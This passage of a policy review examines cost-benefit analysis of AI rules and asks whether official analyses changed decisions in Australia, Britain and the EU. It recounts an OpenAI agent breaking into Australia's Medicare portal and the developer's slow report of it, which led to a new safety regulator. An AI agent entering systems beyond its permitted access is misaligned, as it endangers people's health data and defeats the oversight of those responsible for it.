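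This would not matter if agencies regulated everything they could, because OIRA would only have to stop the bad rules. Livermore thinks that picture is a caricature. A new rule takes years of procedure and may be struck down in court, while courts very rarely force an agency to act. Agencies set their priorities in response to judges, Congress, the White House and the news, and have no formal duty to start with the rules that would do the most good.

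Livermore gives three reasons why this affects catastrophic risks most. No agency has taken the lead on advanced AI as the Environmental Protection Agency has on pollution. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm live abroad or have not been born, so they can't vote. And people often ignore very small probabilities, even when these add up. A yearly risk of one in a million comes to about 5% over 50,000 years. He concedes that people also tend to overestimate dangers that are vivid or that they dread.

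He proposes a government-wide review led by OIRA. Each agency would submit a plan for examining the catastrophic risks within its remit, and the public would comment. Within 300 days, a working group would recommend new rules or laws. His draft order covers risks that "threaten the continued viability of the national community" and lists AI as a possible source. The review could also propose research funding or changes to the manuals, and would continue in a lighter form after clearing the backlog.

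OIRA has started work on its own initiative before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters", including one in which it urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats. Under Barack Obama, it had agencies re-examine their existing rules, and they found several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that no one can tell whether these efforts were the best use of agencies' time. OIRA is also short of staff, and he thinks the review would need new money from Congress.

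The British experience suggests that Livermore underrates the problem of method. Officials there compared AI rules with doing nothing but left out extinction. An American review could easily leave it out too unless it required at least a breakeven calculation. Livermore also says cost-benefit analysis would already justify available measures against AI risk, but he does not provide a calculation.

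The review could not make agencies act on its findings, and the ten-for-one requirement would discourage them from writing new rules. Congress has at least required the Secretary of Homeland Security to submit a detailed assessment of global catastrophic risks, according to Winter and colleagues. That assessment can show where rules might be worth having, but someone still has to compare the possible rules.

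### Gibson and Tang on caution and revision

*Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025) argues that standard cost-benefit analysis does not suit AI rules well, because the effects are so uncertain and the harm could be "near-existential". It considers breakeven analysis, real options and the precautionary principle as ways to deal with this. Stephen Gibson, who co-wrote the paper, is also an official reviewer. He has chaired the UK's Regulatory Policy Committee since April 2021, according to the government's biographical page, *Stephen Gibson*. He was also a senior fellow at Harvard, which published the paper.

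Gibson and Tang conclude that governments should err on the side of caution. They also want governments to treat a rule as an investment they can delay, expand, revise or abandon. That means monitoring how well the rule works and reopening the decision when new evidence arrives. They suggest better qualitative reasoning and, following environmental policy, a standard measure of regulatory risk.

Caution and flexibility can conflict. Rinehart uses the same real options theory to argue against early AI laws, and Gans finds a case for adopting AI faster when people learn about its harms by using it. Gibson and Tang's position is strongest where the harm would be irreversible and the rule would be easy to repeal, as with a duty to test models for dangerous abilities.

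The standard measure is attractive but would be hard to create. Environmental analysts can multiply tonnes of carbon by an official price because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. AI harms have no such unit, because a wrongful loan refusal has little in common with a stolen model. Even the carbon price has been contested. Livermore recounts that the Obama and Biden administrations counted damage worldwide while the first Trump administration counted only domestic damage, and that critics objected to officials developing the figure in private. An AI measure would require many more judgements of this kind.

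Companies may also dislike rules that the government keeps reopening, since they can't plan for requirements that might change at any time. Fixed review dates would reduce this problem. British departments already write reviews of some regulations after they take effect, and Gibson's committee checks them, so the government could use this process to reconsider an AI rule. Decisions not to regulate get no equivalent review, even if the evidence changes.

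## Have these analyses changed what governments decided?

Official cost estimates have rarely changed what governments decided about AI safety rules. The closest case is Australia, where the government dropped its mandatory guardrails less than four months after the Productivity Commission advised a pause. But ministers had other reasons for dropping them, and they brought back similar duties within a year.

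An analysis influenced a decision if the decision came after it, the decision-makers cited it, and they would probably have decided differently without it. The last condition matters most and is the hardest to check. The best evidence is usually what ministers wanted before they saw the analysis, and whether they later changed their minds even though the analysis had not changed.

Governments also use analysis to justify choices they have already made. Ministers can then cite the analysis and announce the policy after publishing it, even though the analysis did not affect the decision. Ministers can also follow advice without naming it, so citation alone is weak evidence of whether an analysis changed a decision.

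| Decision | Did an official analysis come first? | Did the government cite it? | Would the decision have differed without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU proposes the AI Act (2021) | Yes | Yes | In detail at most |
| UK prefers a duty on regulators (2023) | The main policy came first | Yes | Probably not |
| EU proposes delaying the high-risk rules (2025) | No full analysis | Only a savings estimate | Probably not |
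| Australia drops the guardrails (2025) | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Australia announces AI standards (July 2026) | None published | No | Not applicable |
| Australia announces a safety regulator (November 2026) | None published | No | Not applicable |

An estimate can also have an effect when people quote it. In California, opponents of the privacy agency's rules used the agency's own figures to argue against the rules.

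### Australia drops the mandatory guardrails

The government proposed mandatory guardrails in September 2024, and the Productivity Commission's interim report advised pausing them in August 2025. On 2 December the government published the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), which keeps existing laws as "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) wrote that the plan confirmed the guardrails would not go ahead, which they called "a major reversal". The Commission's final report came out later that month, so only the interim report could have influenced the plan, unless ministers saw the final version early.

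The plan closely matches the Commission's advice. It describes Australian law as "largely technology-neutral", leaves each regulator to deal with harms in its own field, and has regulators report gaps to a new AI Safety Institute. But it doesn't mention the Commission or its A$116 billion estimate. It cites the Treasury's review of consumer law, which has no cost estimates.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government was already reviewing existing laws. For example, its health department published the final report of a review of AI in healthcare in July 2025 (Australian Government, 2026), a month before the Commission's interim report.

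Ministers also had other reasons to drop the guardrails. Ed Husic, who had proposed them as industry minister, lost his post after the May 2025 election. Companies had announced plans for Australian data centres that could grow to more than A$100 billion, and the government wanted its plan to give investors "confidence and certainty". It had also agreed to negotiate a technology deal with the United States, and the Trump administration was hostile to foreign rules on American AI companies.

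The government's handling of copyright suggests that it took only the advice it liked. In The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026), Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, writes that the Commission argued in 2025 for lifting copyright restrictions on AI training. The government ruled out such an exception. Commissioner Stephen King recounts in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* (2026) that the Commission's final report then advised against rushing to change copyright law. On copyright, the government may have influenced the Commission more than the reverse.

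The interim report probably made it easier to abandon the guardrails, because ministers could point to independent economists who opposed them. It may also have sped up the decision. But the government had a new minister, investors to attract and an American deal to negotiate, so it would quite likely have dropped or weakened the guardrails anyway. The A$116 billion figure probably did not decide the matter, since it does not show what the guardrails would have cost.

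### The standards of July 2026

In April 2026 the government still held to its plan. It had given the AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years, and said the institute "will not be a regulator". On 15 July, the Prime Minister announced mandatory standards for AI and a new Office of AI in his department to design them. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton said in *AI in Australia's interests* that they expected to legislate the standards early in 2027.

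Law firms disagreed about how much had changed. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) described a reversal and concluded that the government now believed AI needed "purpose-built regulation". Maddocks' *Commonwealth Government announces Australian Standards for AI* (2026) described the standards as building on the December plan.

Maddocks was more accurate about safety, since the July announcement mentions safety requirements only in passing. Most of the announcement concerned large data centres, which would have to pay for new power supplies and grid connections and use water efficiently. The government also promised that artists would control whether companies could train AI on their work.

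Five consumer safety priorities followed on 20 July. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), they included stronger privacy law, a duty on technology companies to design safe products, and a review of whether consumer law covers AI agents that shop for people. Most of these would extend existing law or apply to more than AI, as the Commission had recommended. None specifically required frontier developers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

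King welcomed the July speech and wrote that the Commission "strongly supports" reviewing existing laws and filling the gaps. He also accepted national standards for data centres if they were "targeted and proportionate", but warned against "knee-jerk regulation". The speech therefore marked a change of direction on data centres, but not yet a rejection of the Commission's advice on safety.

Local worries about electricity bills and water are likely causes of the July announcement, as are complaints from artists. King also mentions recent American limits on access to frontier models, which had raised doubts about whether Australia could rely on foreign suppliers. An OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal in June, but the breach could not have prompted the announcement because the government did not learn of it until September.

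### The Medicare breach and the safety regulator

The portal belonged to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

In October a parliamentary committee with members from both main parties sent Albanese its early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report on safety. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the committee and said the company would support mandatory incident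 reporting.

On 10 November the government announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose large fines. Developers will have to manage serious risks, build security into every stage of development, and report serious incidents quickly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, they will also have to publish their safety plans and allow testing by outside experts, which the AI Safety Institute will carry out.

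The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. One is that agencies consider changes to criminal law, such as an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm. The parliamentary committee also proposed a safety regulator in its final report later that month, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

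These duties resemble the guardrails the government had abandoned eleven months earlier, but they apply only to AI developers, while the guardrails also covered companies that use AI for high-risk purposes. The Commission's estimate had not changed in the meantime, and the government published no new one. The breach is a much better explanation for the government's change of course. The announcement came two months after ministers learned of the breach, and they cited it as their reason. In April, they had stressed that the AI Safety Institute would not regulate.

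Although the breach that prompted this large change in policy did little damage, it showed that an AI agent could get into a government system and that its developer could take months to tell the government. This supports a duty to report incidents, which should cost little. It gives less support to a new regulator with large fines, whose value depends on how likely worse incidents are and how many of them the regulator would prevent. The government has not published an estimate of either.

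The breach may also have exposed a gap in existing law. Reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. If the government had followed the Commission's advice, it would have tried amending existing law first. Instead, it announced the regulator while still considering changes to criminal law, without showing that those changes would be insufficient.

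The Commission does not appear to have published a view on the regulator. In September its chair, Danielle Wood, wrote in an article about regulation in general that governments face "immense and immediate pressure" to respond when something goes wrong (Climate Control News, *Red tape warning*, 2026). She cited a survey finding that company boards spent 55% of their time on compliance in 2025, up from 24% ten years earlier. Her description fits the November announcement, though a quick response to an incident can still be right.

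### Is there an impact analysis of the Australian standards?

The government does not appear to have published an impact analysis of the standards or the regulator. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Australian Government Impact Analysis status, 2025-26* (2026) lists the analyses the office published in the year to 30 June 2026, and none concerns AI. It does include an analysis of water-efficiency rules for commercial ice makers, rules that would cost A$83,000 a year. The list ends two weeks before Albanese announced the standards in July, but the announcement contains no cost estimate or mention of an analysis.

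The standards will almost certainly need an impact analysis, because the cost of new power supplies should push the regulatory burden on large data centres well past the threshold. According to the Office of Impact Analysis, the analysis should inform each "key decision", which can include narrowing the range of options. By July, Albanese had publicly committed to mandatory standards, and by November he had committed to a regulator. An analysis that officials write for the 2027 bill will therefore come too late to influence either choice, unless ministers are willing to back down.

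The analysis could still influence the details of the law, such as which developers it covers, how quickly they must report incidents and how large the fines are. These details could matter a great deal. In the British and European estimates, the total depended mainly on how many systems the rules covered.

The analysis would also need to consider the committee's proposal to make early access to models a condition of training them in Australia, which might lead some companies to train their models elsewhere. *Getting it right* (2026), a September consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, said that Australia could not afford to forgo investment in data centres. Officials would have to weigh any lost investment against the value of learning about dangerous abilities before a model's release.

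The government could avoid writing a new analysis by getting an exemption or using an existing review, but neither looks easy. Albanese granted only one exemption in 2025–26, and a bill that ministers have planned for months is hard to call unforeseen. If officials used an existing review, they would have to publish it. The government has released only the recommendations of its rapid review, and Albanese suggested that it withheld the full report for national security reasons.

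Abandoning the guardrails did not require an impact analysis, because that decision changed no existing rule. Livermore criticizes American review because nobody has to assess a decision not to regulate, and the same criticism applies here.

The Treasury does not appear to have published a cost estimate for the standards either. It did publish economic forecasts in its September Intergenerational Report. According to Browne, it expects productivity to grow by an average of 1.2% a year, with AI contributing only a fraction of that. He also notes that the Commission valued AI at between A$26 billion and A$116 billion. The lower figure is close to what Acemoglu's original assumptions would give for Australia.

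Browne contrasts these modest numbers with ministers' language. The week before, the communications minister, Anika Wells, had said that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human experts, had already arrived. If she is right, the official forecasts are probably far too low. An impact analysis would have the same problem, because a baseline in which AI changes little leaves little room for large benefits or dangers.

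### Britain's preferred option and the missing AI bill

British ministers proposed non-binding principles, applied by existing regulators, in a policy paper of July 2022. Officials published their analysis in March 2023, together with the white paper it was supposed to inform. Ministers cannot have chosen the duty on regulators because of the totals in the analysis, since doing nothing came out better. The £7.5 billion estimate gave them another argument against a central regulator, but they already preferred a lighter approach.

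Ministers began with the voluntary principles and never put the duty into law. Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated this aim in that month's King's Speech but has not introduced a general AI bill.

The 2023 analysis can't explain why the bill was promised or delayed, because officials did not estimate the cost of rules aimed only at frontier developers. The government wanted international agreement first, and it may also have been concerned about relations with the United States. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. This suggests that the British government was moving closer to the American position, but it does not show that American pressure stopped the bill. The government later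 tried to use a cyber security bill to gain powers to inspect AI companies, which suggests that it still sees some need for binding rules.

### The EU's negative opinion and the delay to high-risk rules

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's negative opinion on the AI Act delayed the proposal until officials had explained their options more clearly, but it may not have changed the law itself. The published proposal banned the same number of practices as the draft, four, and the Commission kept the estimate of the cost per system that the Board had questioned.

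The decision to regulate AI was political and came before the analysis. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, before she took office as Commission president. In a white paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed binding requirements for high-risk uses, nine months before it sent the draft analysis to the Board. The analysis may have helped officials decide what those requirements should contain.

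Official cost evidence had even less influence on the later duties on general-purpose models, because the Commission had not estimated their cost. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 better explains those duties, since millions of people were soon using a type of AI that the original proposal had hardly considered.

The 2026 delay to the high-risk rules is harder to judge, because cost was one of the main arguments for it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled one out, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. It had not carried out a full impact analysis in between. Much of the evidence industry quoted dated from 2021, so those figures alone can't explain why the Commission changed its mind.

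The lack of technical standards is part of the explanation and was a good reason for some delay, though the Commission did not publish a separate estimate of what companies would save by waiting for the standards.

Political pressure probably explains much of the rest. European companies wanted relief, and EU leaders had become much more worried about falling behind the United States and China. In August 2025, President Trump also threatened tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and online platform rules he considered unfair to American companies. He did not name the AI Act, so the threat is weak evidence about this decision. The Commission seems to have used its estimate of the savings mainly to support a decision it had already made.

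### Incidents, elections, lobbying and trade

Of the other explanations, incidents have the strongest evidence. The Medicare breach meets the test of influence better than any of the official analyses, because the Australian government changed course soon afterwards and gave the breach as the reason. But incidents can mislead governments, which may respond faster to a small breach at a government department than to a larger danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

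Elections changed who made the decisions, but did not always change the result. Australia appointed a new industry minister after its election and then dropped the guardrails. Britain elected a government that had promised binding rules, but still has no general AI law.

Industry lobbying probably mattered most in the EU. It explains Australia's November decision much less well, since the new duties will fall on AI companies. OpenAI's support for mandatory reporting may have made that part of the plan easier to announce, but its officials were speaking after a serious failure and had good reason to be cooperative.

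Trade pressure is the hardest of these to assess, because governments rarely admit to giving in to it. It could have contributed to the 2025 decisions in Britain, the EU and Australia. But in November 2026 the Australian government announced rules that will mostly affect American developers, so any such pressure was not strong enough to prevent them after the breach.

Analyses might have more influence if governments prepared them before an incident. After the breach, Australian ministers had to act quickly, and the Commission had never estimated the cost of the guardrails or any narrower alternative. With those estimates, ministers could have compared a reporting duty, compulsory testing and a full regulator before choosing.
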